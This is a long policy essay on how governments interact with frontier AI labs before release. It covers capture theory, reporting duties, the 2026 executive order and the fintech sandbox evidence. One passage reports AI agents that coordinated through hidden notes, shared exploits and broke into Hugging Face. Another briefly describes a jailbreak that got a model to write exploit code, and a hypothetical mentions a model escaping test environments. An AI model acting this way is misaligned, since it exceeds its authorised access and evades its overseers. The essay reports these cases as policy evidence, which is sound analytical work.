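*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of 17 interviews about how companies influence AI policy. Kevin Wei conducted the interviews early in 2024, and each lasted 40 to 60 minutes. He spoke to AI policy experts from government, universities, think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States. None of those he contacted was then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. He showed the experts a list of possible channels of influence and asked what was missing and which ones mattered most. Two of his colleagues then classified the answers independently.

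| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | What it involves | Remedies proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer officials towards some risks and away from others | Let outside groups in at an early stage |
| Advocacy | 13 | Companies lobby through private meetings, dinners and panels | More disclosure and stronger civil society groups |
| Academic capture | 10 | Researchers depend on companies for money and computing power | Independent funding and computing power |
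| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold important facts and publicise favourable ones | Reporting requirements and checks on companies' claims |
| Status | 7 | Politicians defer to admired executives and engineers | More varied backgrounds among officials, and more awareness of the problem |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies pay for articles and host events with news outlets | More transparency and stronger civil society groups |

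Agenda-setting came first, which supports the worry about who frames the problem. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they have better data. An expert at a British think tank described workshops where companies tell policymakers which harms matter. Most of the experts feared weak rules or none at all, and only three talked about companies using policy against competitors. One expert called Stigler's kind of barrier to entry irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

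The counts are less precise than they look because the sample was small and not random, and showing people a list of channels probably encouraged them to name more. Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. None suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry as Kwak says financial regulators did with banks. The study also concerns lawmaking, not confidential talks about unreleased models. The European interviewee who said that "the very early stage" may matter most was talking about a law that nobody had yet drafted.

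Two of the proposed remedies conflict when applied to early contact. Wei and colleagues recommend reporting requirements so that officials know more, a goal many supporters of early contact share. They also recommend early access for outside groups, but a lab is unlikely to describe its next training run in front of its critics. An institute could instead consult outsiders about which questions to put to every lab and keep only the answers confidential.

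Governments also need staff who understand the technology, and most such people work for the companies. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, Von Knebel examines secondments, in which people move temporarily between industry and government. Canada, for example, plans to bring 50 outside leaders from technology, finance, science and other fields into its public service. Von Knebel cites some studies in which companies preferred to hire regulators who had been tougher than average, perhaps because toughness showed competence. Other evidence suggests that commissioners who later joined an industry became friendlier to it during their last year in office. Researchers have looked for both effects among bank supervisors. In AI, two of Wei's interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official and critic of the technology industry.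 After co-founding the AI company Mistral, he lobbied for a provision in the European Union's AI Act that would exempt the company.

Von Knebel also warns that borrowed experts can leave a government more dependent on industry if it never builds its own knowledge. An institute that sends every hard question to former lab employees may have this problem even if they are all honest.

### What would prove capture

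Carpenter and Moss think people allege capture far too easily. Their example is an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created a new federal commission. Olney predicted that the commission would grow "inclined" to take the railways' view. The letter shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the outcome expected, but scholars have quoted it ever since as evidence that his prediction came true. Carpenter and Moss also reject Stigler's habit of inferring a policy's purpose from who gained by it, because almost any regulation benefits somebody.

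Carpenter and Moss propose a three-part test for capture. Whoever alleges it should offer an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, and then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. The accuser should also show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Carpenter and Moss apply the same standard to cultural capture. They accept that it may miss some real cases, but think false accusations are currently the more common mistake.

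Suppose that before an early briefing with a frontier lab, an institute writes down which results would lead it to recommend a delay. The lab later produces such a result, and the institute's draft report recommends a delay, but the final version doesn't. Messages show that the lab pressed for the change to protect its launch date and gave no good technical reason. This evidence might pass the test if the same thing happened several times, because Carpenter and Moss define capture as consistent or repeated. The case would be stronger if reviewers who had never met the lab read the same evidence and reached harsher conclusions than the institute.

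To find that kind of evidence, people outside the institute must eventually be able to read drafts, minutes and messages. Officials seldom publish such records, and the US government has not even published its framework for early access to models. A lack of proven cases is therefore weak evidence that capture is rare.

Because Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires intent, it also excludes an official who goes easy on a plan because she once approved it, unless the lab sought her advice for that purpose. Her leniency puts the public at the same risk either way. An institute could test for this problem by randomly assigning some safeguards to the official who advised on them and others to a colleague who did not, then comparing how many faults each finds. Frontier labs release few models, but each model has many safeguards, so the comparison might be feasible within a few years.

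Carpenter and Moss draw a distinction that helps the supporters of early contact. Strong capture leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation, or so badly served that the whole policy needs replacing, while weak capture reduces the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common. If early talks make officials somewhat too kind to a lab but also lead the lab to fix a serious fault, the public may still gain. Kwak thinks governments shouldn't ignore cultural capture merely because it is hard to prove. Keeping minutes of early meetings is one easy precaution, and it would also supply some of the evidence that Carpenter and Moss ask for.

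## The case that early contact needs law behind it

Some writers think the main trouble with early contact between governments and frontier labs is that very little law governs it. Unless a law requires minutes of early meetings, for example, officials will keep them only if they choose to. These writers complain that a lab with no duty to report can keep quiet about anything that might delay its product, and that officials whose powers have no clear limits can pressure a lab into steps they could not lawfully order. The worry about silent labs comes mostly from people who fear dangerous models, while groups on the left and right that seldom agree share the worry about officials.

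A duty to report would deal with silent labs, but on its own it might also give officials more to threaten labs with.

### What a lab can keep to itself

Suppose a lab discovers halfway through training that its new model is unexpectedly good at escaping from test environments. If the lab tells officials, they may ask it to pause, while a rival that says nothing carries on. A legal duty to report removes most of that disadvantage because it binds the rival too.

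Voluntary schemes also miss labs that choose not to take part. The Congressional Research Service, which advises American lawmakers, warns in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that major developers may decline voluntary reviews, and that a review may be too short to find the risks. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier agreed to let a federal standards agency test their models, but those agreements did not cover other frontier labs or provide for a public account of the testing.

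Some harm happens before there is a finished model to test. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, relays an account of an August 2026 talk in which two OpenAI researchers explained how the company's agents came to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The researchers traced the incident to early May, when agents evaluating an unreleased model struggled with security tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The agents then shared partial exploits and divided up the work. Officials who first see a model shortly before its launch would hear of such an incident too late to prevent it.

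The enforcement game from the case for early contact shows how much a legal duty might change. A lab that hides something gains 1 at once, and a weak institute that catches it can cost it 1 in every later period. Suppose a law adds a fine *F*, which the lab pays as soon as officials catch it. Candour then pays when

*q* × [*d*/(1 − *d*) + *F*] ≥ 1,

where *q* is again the chance of detection and *d* the lab's discount factor. If officials catch one evasion in ten and *d* is 0.8, the fine must be at least six times what the lab gained by hiding. If inspections and protected whistleblowers raise the chance of detection to one in four, the lab has a selfish reason to be candid without any fine. The power to demand documents may therefore matter as much as the size of the penalty.

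Fines can also deter a lab that cares nothing about its future relations with officials. But if officials detect one evasion in ten, the fine would have to be ten times the gain. A lab that expects its next model to make it enormously rich might still decide to pay.

### The American reporting duty, 2023 to 2025

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, went further towards compulsory sharing of development plans than any other federal measure. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from any company that was developing, or showed an intent to develop, a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

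The company had to describe its current and planned training, how it protected the work from theft, who held the model's weights, and what its own adversarial tests had found. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and power, a requirement that would have been hard to evade because a building full of chips is difficult to hide. But the order gave officials no power to test the model themselves or to forbid a training run or release.

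In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have required the reports every quarter and made them cover training planned for the next six months. It never finalized the rule. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government survey industries important to national defence, and critics argued that Congress had never meant the law to be used this way.

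President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The duty had lasted less than fifteen months. Probably no more than a handful of models crossed the threshold in that time, and the reports were confidential, so nobody outside government can say whether they made any model safer. The episode does show that a duty is of little use to either side if a president can end it alone. A lab needs to expect the duty to survive the next election before it builds a reporting team, and so does an agency before it hires people who can read the reports.

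### The European duty to notify

The European Union put its notification rule in a statute, the AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training uses more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. The drafters reasoned that developers reserve computing power well in advance and so know roughly how large a model will be before they finish training it. The Commission told developers in July 2025 guidelines to estimate the total number of operations before the main training run starts.

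The duty took effect in August 2025. A year later the Commission gained the power to enforce it with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. If the Commission caught one evasion in ten, the expected fine would be at most $150 million, so a lab that stood to gain more than that might still be tempted to hide a model.

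In a notice of this kind, the developer shows that a model is large and may argue that it is harmless despite its size, but need not forecast dangerous abilities or give the dates of planned tests. Developers that have signed the accompanying voluntary code of practice do not have to give the Commission a fuller safety report until around the time they put the model on the market. The duty to notify may not cover a model that a lab builds purely for its own research and never offers in Europe.

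The developer also does not need anyone's approval to train or release the model. The Commission can demand access to evaluate it, and can restrict it or withdraw it from the market if it finds a serious risk. Europe's power to act later is strong, but its duty to share plans is probably too limited to satisfy someone who mainly fears what a model may do inside the lab.

### From notice to approval

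Other proposals would give officials a more active role. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged American senators to create an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. But in May 2025 he told senators that requiring approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework under which a developer would notify an oversight body before training a very large model and would need a licence before releasing it. The evaluation would consider only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would instead bar anyone from deploying an advanced system without joining a testing programme at the Department of Energy.

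Wills goes furthest of these, because he would require a lab to accept supervision before it trained a large model.

| Scheme | Sharing a plan | Access to a model | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023, revoked in 2025 | Compulsory reports on planned training | None; labs reported their own test results | None |
| EU AI Act | Compulsory notice once the developer knows a model will pass the threshold | The Commission can demand it | None needed, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
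| Senators' framework of 2024 | Compulsory notice before training | Evaluation before release | Licence needed to release |
| Wills's supervision | Part of continuing oversight | Part of continuing oversight | Lab must accept supervision before training |

The best argument for requiring approval of the training run, and not only the release, is that theft and accidents inside the lab can happen before release. An official who can only block the release can do nothing about them. But to approve or refuse a training run, she would have to decide based on forecasts. If she refuses, nobody learns whether the model would have been dangerous, and the lab can always say that it would have been fine.

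The law could avoid this problem by letting officials judge only what they can check before training. For example, they could refuse permission because the lab's security is too weak to protect the weights, without predicting what the model will be able to do. They could also attach conditions, such as a pause if an intermediate version shows dangerous abilities on an agreed test. But any power to refuse also gives the lab more reason to win officials over, as in Laffont and Tirole's model.

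Congress has plenty of draft bills. Nolan reports that Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsors the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI "where it can be seen and questioned." By then, the Trump administration had turned to the security agencies instead, without a new statute.

### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of the order concerns defence, such as a clearinghouse where government and industry can share what they know about software flaws, but Section 3 deals with unreleased models.

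Section 3(a) directs officials to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), in consultation with others, decides whether a model crosses the threshold and so becomes a "covered frontier model". Labs can't look up the threshold, although officials may share assessments with developers when they think it appropriate. The definition covers only cyber capability, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered.

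Under Section 3(b), officials are to design a three-part voluntary framework with developers. The first part lets a developer ask the government whether a model "under development" counts as covered. This is the closest the order comes to having developers share a development plan, but they aren't asked to disclose their computing power, data, planned safeguards or launch date, and the order sets no deadline for the government's answer.

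Next, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". Officials must protect the company's secrets, including from leaks by insiders. Under the order's wording, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and the public could wait considerably longer, though news reports often describe this as a review before public release. The order has no clause on what officials should do if they find something dangerous.

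Finally, developers can work with the government to choose those partners. The aim is to give defenders a head start, which is sensible enough. But this also lets officials influence who a lab's first customers are, which is close to influencing the release itself.

Under section 3(c), nothing in "this section" authorises compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. That limit applies only to section 3, not to the powers agencies hold under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Section 5 also includes the standard provision that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a lab that believed officials were running a de facto licensing scheme could not sue them for breaching 3(c).

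### The summer of 2026

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, went to the public, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to block access by all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

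Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, complained that the letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that someone had shown officials a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. It also pointed out that the American government and others had spent weeks testing those safeguards before the launch.

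Amazon researchers found the jailbreak by prompting Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including much weaker ones that had stayed on sale. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users got Fable 5 back the next day.

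Government pressure clearly changed the product. It is much less clear that the pressure made the public safer if weaker models could already do the same thing, although that comparison comes from the company whose sales were at stake. The episode also shows how little early access can settle. Anthropic had let government testers try its model before launch, and the government still withdrew it three days after release over a finding from elsewhere.

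As OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked it to limit the release to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request to an American AI company before a launch. OpenAI agreed, and about 20 companies got the model on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

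OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shown officials its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand. It called this a short-term step towards a wide release and did not want such a process to become the long-term default. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, after saying it had received a green light from the government. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman described "collaborative back and forth" with the commerce and treasury secretaries and said OpenAI had made many changes during the talks.

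In these few weeks OpenAI shared a plan, gave officials an early look at the model's capabilities and then waited for permission, although the executive order required none of this. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic, and that the export controls now act as a threat to every lab. This is an inference, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to be careful with a model it considered its best yet at cybersecurity. But a lab that has read about a competitor losing its main product overnight has reason to cooperate even without an explicit threat.

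People with very different politics reached the same view. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of OpenAI's limited preview, argues that the order had in effect created an involuntary approval system. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it the worst kind of licensing, because officials acted after the launch and had no agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous.

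Both coercion and capture can result when officials decide case by case and in private. Officials can be harsh to a company they dislike and lenient to one they like, and outsiders can't tell which decisions had good technical reasons. Anthropic had been in a separate dispute with the Defense Department since February and had taken it to court in March. The Center for American Progress accepts that the June controls may have been legitimate, but thinks this history makes it hard to give the administration the benefit of the doubt.

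### The framework nobody can read

A White House official told Semafor that the voluntary framework the order called for was ready by its 1 August deadline. Officials presented it to invited companies on 4 August and decided not to publish it. People who attended described parts of it to reporters.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the scheme applies to closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, neither of which is clearly defined. It leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the 30-day review, the lab keeps the model in a high-security environment, logs everyone who uses it and limits its own employees' access. The limit on employees could matter a good deal for safety, because few other schemes cover what a lab does internally with an unreleased model.

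Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release rather than early versions. If the reports are right, the framework has mostly become a scheme for access to finished models. The order's phrase about models "under development" still allows labs to talk to the government sooner, but the reported contents give them little reason to.

Secrecy also gives an unfair advantage to companies that have read the framework, because they can design their tests and schedule their launches around it while others must guess. Semafor reported concern in the industry that firms left out of the briefing would not volunteer for review because they knew too little about it. Makers of open models escape the review, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that the government appears to have approved.

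It is unclear how many smaller developers officials left out. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that officials generally excluded smaller and open-source companies. Nolan's source remembered only a handful of companies in the room, yet Fortune (2026) reported that a variety of smaller companies attended alongside Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Perhaps a few small companies got in and most did not, but there is no published guest list to check.

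On 9 September, 28 organisations asked President Trump to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen, a consumer group on the left, to Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for small government. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accept that the government may need to keep some parts secret, but argue that a framework known only to the largest companies could strengthen those companies' hold on the market and "enable regulatory capture". The letter claims only that secrecy puts smaller developers at a disadvantage, although people often cite it as evidence that officials shut them out.

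The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers and whether it stops labs from sharing models with foreign governments.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of leading AI companies announced another voluntary agreement, an "accord" on safety standards. It includes independent audits and protections against models getting into systems they should not reach, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other," according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*.

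The accord had no dates until early December, when SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to set up internal safety-monitoring teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for those controls by the end of January 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). None of the dated commitments requires a lab to tell the government about a model it plans to train.

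### What American law allows

No American statute clearly lets an agency license AI models. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed licensing through its June order without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. Courts have grown stricter about agencies' claims to power. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), agencies have needed clear authorisation from Congress to decide questions of great economic and political importance. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges have decided for themselves what an ambiguous statute means, instead of deferring to any reasonable reading by the agency.

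Commerce's order to Anthropic relied on export law. The department used a confidential "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives several reasons to doubt that the law reaches this far. One rule the letter cited concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, yet the order covered nearly every foreigner in the world.

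It is also unclear what Anthropic was exporting. When a foreigner in the United States uses American technology, the law treats it as an export only if the company "releases" technology or source code to that person. Someone who uses Fable 5 sees its answers but not its weights or code. The government could reply that foreign labs can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own models on large numbers of its answers. But the same rules do not treat handing over an ordinary compiled program as a release of its source code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the program.

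The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Such cases are hard to bring because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to contest agency actions. Anyone worried about coercion has reason to object, because the government used a power that courts review unusually lightly, in a way its drafters probably never imagined.

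Even a new statute would have to satisfy the First Amendment. If a model or its answers count as speech, requiring a licence to release the model would be a prior restraint, a government ban imposed before anyone has spoken, and American courts rarely allow those. Courts have not settled whether they do count as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of a case about a chatbot, that the chatbot's output was speech.

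The Supreme Court has tolerated some licensing of expression. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), it required film censors to prove that a film was unprotected, decide quickly and give the exhibitor prompt access to a court. A licensing law for AI could copy those safeguards. A scheme that rested on a classified threshold, with no deadline and no appeal, would be much harder to defend in court.

An older case, *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), concerned a scheme that was voluntary in name. A Rhode Island commission wrote to book distributors, listing titles it found objectionable and thanking them for their cooperation. It had no power to ban anything, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecution, and a police officer usually visited afterwards. The Supreme Court held that this was censorship. If models are speech, a lab could make a similar argument about a White House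 request that arrives two weeks after a competitor has lost its product, but it would have to be willing to sue the officials who will review its next model.

A duty to report is on safer legal ground than a licence because it delays nobody's speech, but a court could still block it. In 2024 an appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they define and police hate speech and similar content. A report on computing power and security measures is very different, because it doesn't require the company to take a position on a political controversy.

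### Why some would keep it voluntary

Opponents of new legislation think voluntary sharing already gives the government most of what it needs. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, notes that CAISI tests frontier models before release under agreements with the labs. It takes up a suggestion by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier that labs could, without a new law, show CAISI any model with materially new capabilities a few weeks before launch, so that officials would have time to find threats and warn whoever needed to know.

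The institute's main fear is that presidents would abuse any power Congress creates to hold up AI models. A future administration could delay a model because its answers were politically unwelcome or because its maker had backed the president's opponent. The Center for American Progress, which supports legislation, sees potential for similar abuses under the present arrangement. For example, officials could name one political party's national committee as a "trusted partner" shortly before an election and leave out the other party's.

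Voluntary contact may also produce franker conversation. A lab that knows officials can't stop its launch has less to lose by admitting a problem, and an engineer may say things informally that a lawyer would remove from a compulsory report. Statutes in this field also become outdated quickly. A threshold in computing operations that seems sensible when Congress passes it may soon cover ordinary models, or miss small but dangerous ones.

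The events of June weaken the argument about abuse more than they weaken the other arguments. Officials took one lab's model off the market and delayed another's, even though no statute required approval before release. The realistic alternative to a legal power of refusal may therefore be an improvised one, with no published standard and little chance of appeal. Supporters of voluntary testing can fairly answer that officials misused an existing statute, and that a new one would add to their powers without removing the one they misused.

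Much depends on the law's terms. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, but with compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. It wants these limits to apply whichever legal authority officials use, including export controls. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases, if a statute makes the process transparent, fair, clear and "grounded in technical facts". Anthropic's support is weaker evidence for such a law than it might seem, because a large company can afford the process more easily than a small one, and Stigler argued that companies seek regulation that benefits them.

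A narrower law that only required labs to report planned training runs and worrying test results would avoid most of these objections. Officials could still abuse the law by leaking a company's secrets or overwhelming it with questions, but they could not use the law to stop a launch. The law also would not restrain the officials who used export controls in June. Congress would have to limit those powers separately, and a president of either party would have reason to resist.

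## Did fintech sandboxes and innovation hubs make products safer?

Financial regulators have been talking to start-ups about unfinished products for about ten years, long enough to check some of the claims about early contact. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how financial firms treat their customers, opened the first regulatory sandbox to applications in June 2016. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) reports that there were 73 sandboxes in 57 countries by 2021. If early contact protects the public, finance should be one of the easier places to see it, because there are many firms and customers' losses can be measured in money.

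### How the British hub and sandbox work

A firm with little more than an idea can start with the FCA's innovation hub. Staff point it to the relevant rules, give informal steers and may meet it before it applies for authorisation, the licence most financial businesses need. The ScaleUp Institute's *Scaleup programmes* describes the FCA's services as a sequence from early development to live testing.

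The sandbox is harder to get into. An applicant must show that its product falls within the FCA's remit, is genuinely new and would benefit consumers, and that the firm is ready to test and needs the sandbox to do so. The FCA counts possible harm to consumers or markets against an applicant. In the first two rounds it accepted 50 of 146 applicants, and 41 of them went on to test, according to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017).

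Each accepted firm gets a case officer and currently has around four weeks to prepare its test with that officer, according to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*. The FCA can waive a rule, give individual guidance or promise not to take enforcement action. Most often it grants a restricted authorisation, which lets a start-up do real business up to the volume in its testing plan. The test usually lasts about six months. The firm then has three months to submit a final report and, if the test went well, can apply to have the restrictions lifted.

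Every firm must also have an exit plan so that it can stop the test at any point without leaving customers stranded. The case officer may ask for further safeguards that suit the product, and the FCA's review of the first year gives several examples.

| Product on test | What could go wrong | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Money transfers abroad through a digital currency | The money disappears on the way | The firm guarantees a full refund |
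| A promise to sell a customer's home within 90 days or lend 95% of its value free of interest | The firm can't afford the loans it has promised | The firm holds more capital than the rules require |
| Automated financial advice | The software gives unsuitable advice | A qualified adviser checks the advice before the customer acts on it |

These are real changes, and each addresses an identifiable risk. But the FCA could refuse most of these firms a licence, and the examples don't show how many of the safeguards the firms would have adopted after a friendly conversation alone.

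For a frontier lab, sharing a development plan would be the closest equivalent to using the hub. A sandbox test is more like giving officials access to a finished model, and the restricted authorisation is like permission to release it to a few customers. The British sandbox combines access with permission, so studies of it can't separate the effects of the two.

### Fundraising before and after entry

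*Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, by Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and Merrouche, found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the sandbox. The economists collected data on the capital that British fintech firms raised inside and outside the sandbox between 2014 and 2019. The FCA chooses firms it thinks promising, so simply comparing the two groups would mislead. Because firms entered in batches at different dates, the economists could compare the change in a firm's fundraising after it entered with the change at firms that had not entered by then. This removes the effect of any advantage that a firm had all along.

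After firms entered the sandbox, their chance of raising any capital rose by 50%. They were also more likely to survive and took out more patents. Funding rose more for small and young firms, and more of the money came from first-time and foreign investors. Cornelli and his co-authors conclude that the sandbox gave investors information they could not easily get themselves and lowered firms' regulatory costs.

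Hellmann and colleagues reached a different answer. Where the data allowed, they matched each of the 111 companies that entered the sandbox between 2016 and 2019 with an outside start-up founded in the same industry and year. They then separated "screening", the difference between companies that ever got into the sandbox and those that did not, from "momentum", the change in a company after it enters.

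The study found some screening by the sandbox but no significant momentum after companies entered. Sandbox companies raised capital in 17.4% of quarters, compared with 12.8% for matched companies outside the sandbox, and had about twice as many employees. But they had raised capital in 19.6% of quarters before they entered and only 16.2% afterwards. Based on these figures, the sandbox seems to have picked companies that were already doing well.

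Hellmann and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the statistics. The earlier study let the effect of entering a sandbox vary with a company's characteristics, whereas theirs only controlled for those characteristics. Their fundraising analysis also included only 38 sandbox companies, and its margin of error runs from a fall of about eight percentage points to a rise of about six. If a company starts with a 20% chance of raising money in a quarter, a 50% increase is a rise of ten points, well outside that range. If it starts at 8%, the same increase is a rise of only four points, and both studies could be right.

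Selection may also have affected when firms entered the sandbox. The FCA wants firms that are ready to test, and a firm about to launch would probably be looking for investors anyway, so a before-and-after comparison would overstate how much the sandbox helped. The comparison can also understate the benefit if a firm raises money, spends some of it preparing a sandbox application and then doesn't need to raise more for a year. Comparing early entrants with later ones doesn't fully solve this, since firms choose when to apply.

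Hellmann and colleagues found benefits for other companies. When a start-up entered the sandbox, more high-growth start-ups appeared in the same industry two to three quarters later, and more of them raised capital after a year. One possible reason is imitation. For example, Britain's first regulated equity crowdfunding platform agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes, and later platforms could expect the FCA to accept the same arrangement.

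If this explanation is right, the sandbox also had some effect on the outsiders in these studies, and comparing participants with them would understate its effect. Each early conversation would also matter more, because the rest of the industry may copy a safeguard that officials accept from one firm, whether it is good or weak. Two or three labs talking to an AI safety institute could similarly set a standard for everyone else.

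None of this shows that customers were safer. Of these outcomes, a firm's survival is probably the closest to customer safety, because a payments company that collapses can leave people waiting for their money, but a company can also survive by selling bad products. In *Regulatory Sandboxes*, Allen (2025) reviews ten years of sandboxes and finds little empirical evidence on whether they are good policy. The existing evidence suggests that sandboxes benefit the firms in them, but it does not cover their effect on regulation more broadly.

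### Did anyone count the harm?

The FCA set up its sandbox to promote competition in consumers' interests. The four benefits it hoped for were quicker launches, easier access to finance, more products tested and better consumer protection. As evidence of better protection, it reported in 2017 that every test had kept to the standard safeguards, that staff had worked with firms on extra ones, and that one firm had used its exit plan successfully. That firm ended its test because too few customers wanted the product. The FCA's published indicators did not include complaints, losses or compensation.

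About a third of the firms that tested in the first round changed their business model significantly before a wider launch. This suggests that early testing changes products, but many firms were using the test to find out what customers would pay, and the FCA did not say how many of the changes reduced a risk. Firms also told the FCA that its help had saved them time and money on consultants, and one said that continuous dialogue had led it to write more rigorous policies. These reports are encouraging, but firms had little reason to complain to the regulator that would decide on their authorisation.

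One sandbox test did measure what happened to customers. A large firm and a fintech company tested a product that identified when people could afford to save, and its users saved at a significantly higher rate than a comparable group without it. This is good evidence that the product helped people save, but it doesn't show whether the sandbox improved the product, because nobody compared it with a version developed without the FCA's help.

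The FCA could have gone further by using the records it already had to compare complaints and refunds at the firms it accepted with those at the firms it only just rejected. It had turned away 96 applicants in the first two rounds, and some of them presumably launched anyway. Complaints per thousand customers would have shown a difference sooner than cases of serious harm, which would have been too rare to compare. If one start-up in twenty seriously harms its customers, 50 firms produce two or three cases, and a sandbox that halved the risk would prevent about one.

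There is even less evidence for innovation hubs. The European Supervisory Authorities found that most European hubs use no indicators of their own performance. Buckley et al. (2020) nonetheless prefer hubs to sandboxes. They argue that many of the benefits credited to sandboxes really come from the advice that hubs give, and that hubs avoid most of the drawbacks. This is plausible, especially since the firms that gained most in the funding study were the ones likely to need advice. But the argument is about how to help a fintech industry grow, and it doesn't address consumer harm.

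### The Upstart letter

The American lender Upstart shows what a regulator can learn from one company and how easily the arrangement can end. Upstart uses an AI model to decide who gets a loan and at what price, and banks make loans through its platform. In September 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) gave it a three-year no-action letter. In return, Upstart had to report lending and compliance data regularly, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Issues No-Action Letter To Upstart Network*. The bureau hoped to learn how lenders could use unconventional data to judge borrowers.

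In a second letter, issued in November 2020, the bureau promised not to act against Upstart for discrimination under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, or under its own powers over unfair, deceptive and abusive practices, while the letter was in effect. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022), Upstart had to tell the bureau about any significant change to its model before making it. The bureau therefore gave up some of its power to punish in exchange for advance warning. In 2021 Upstart's partner banks made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion.

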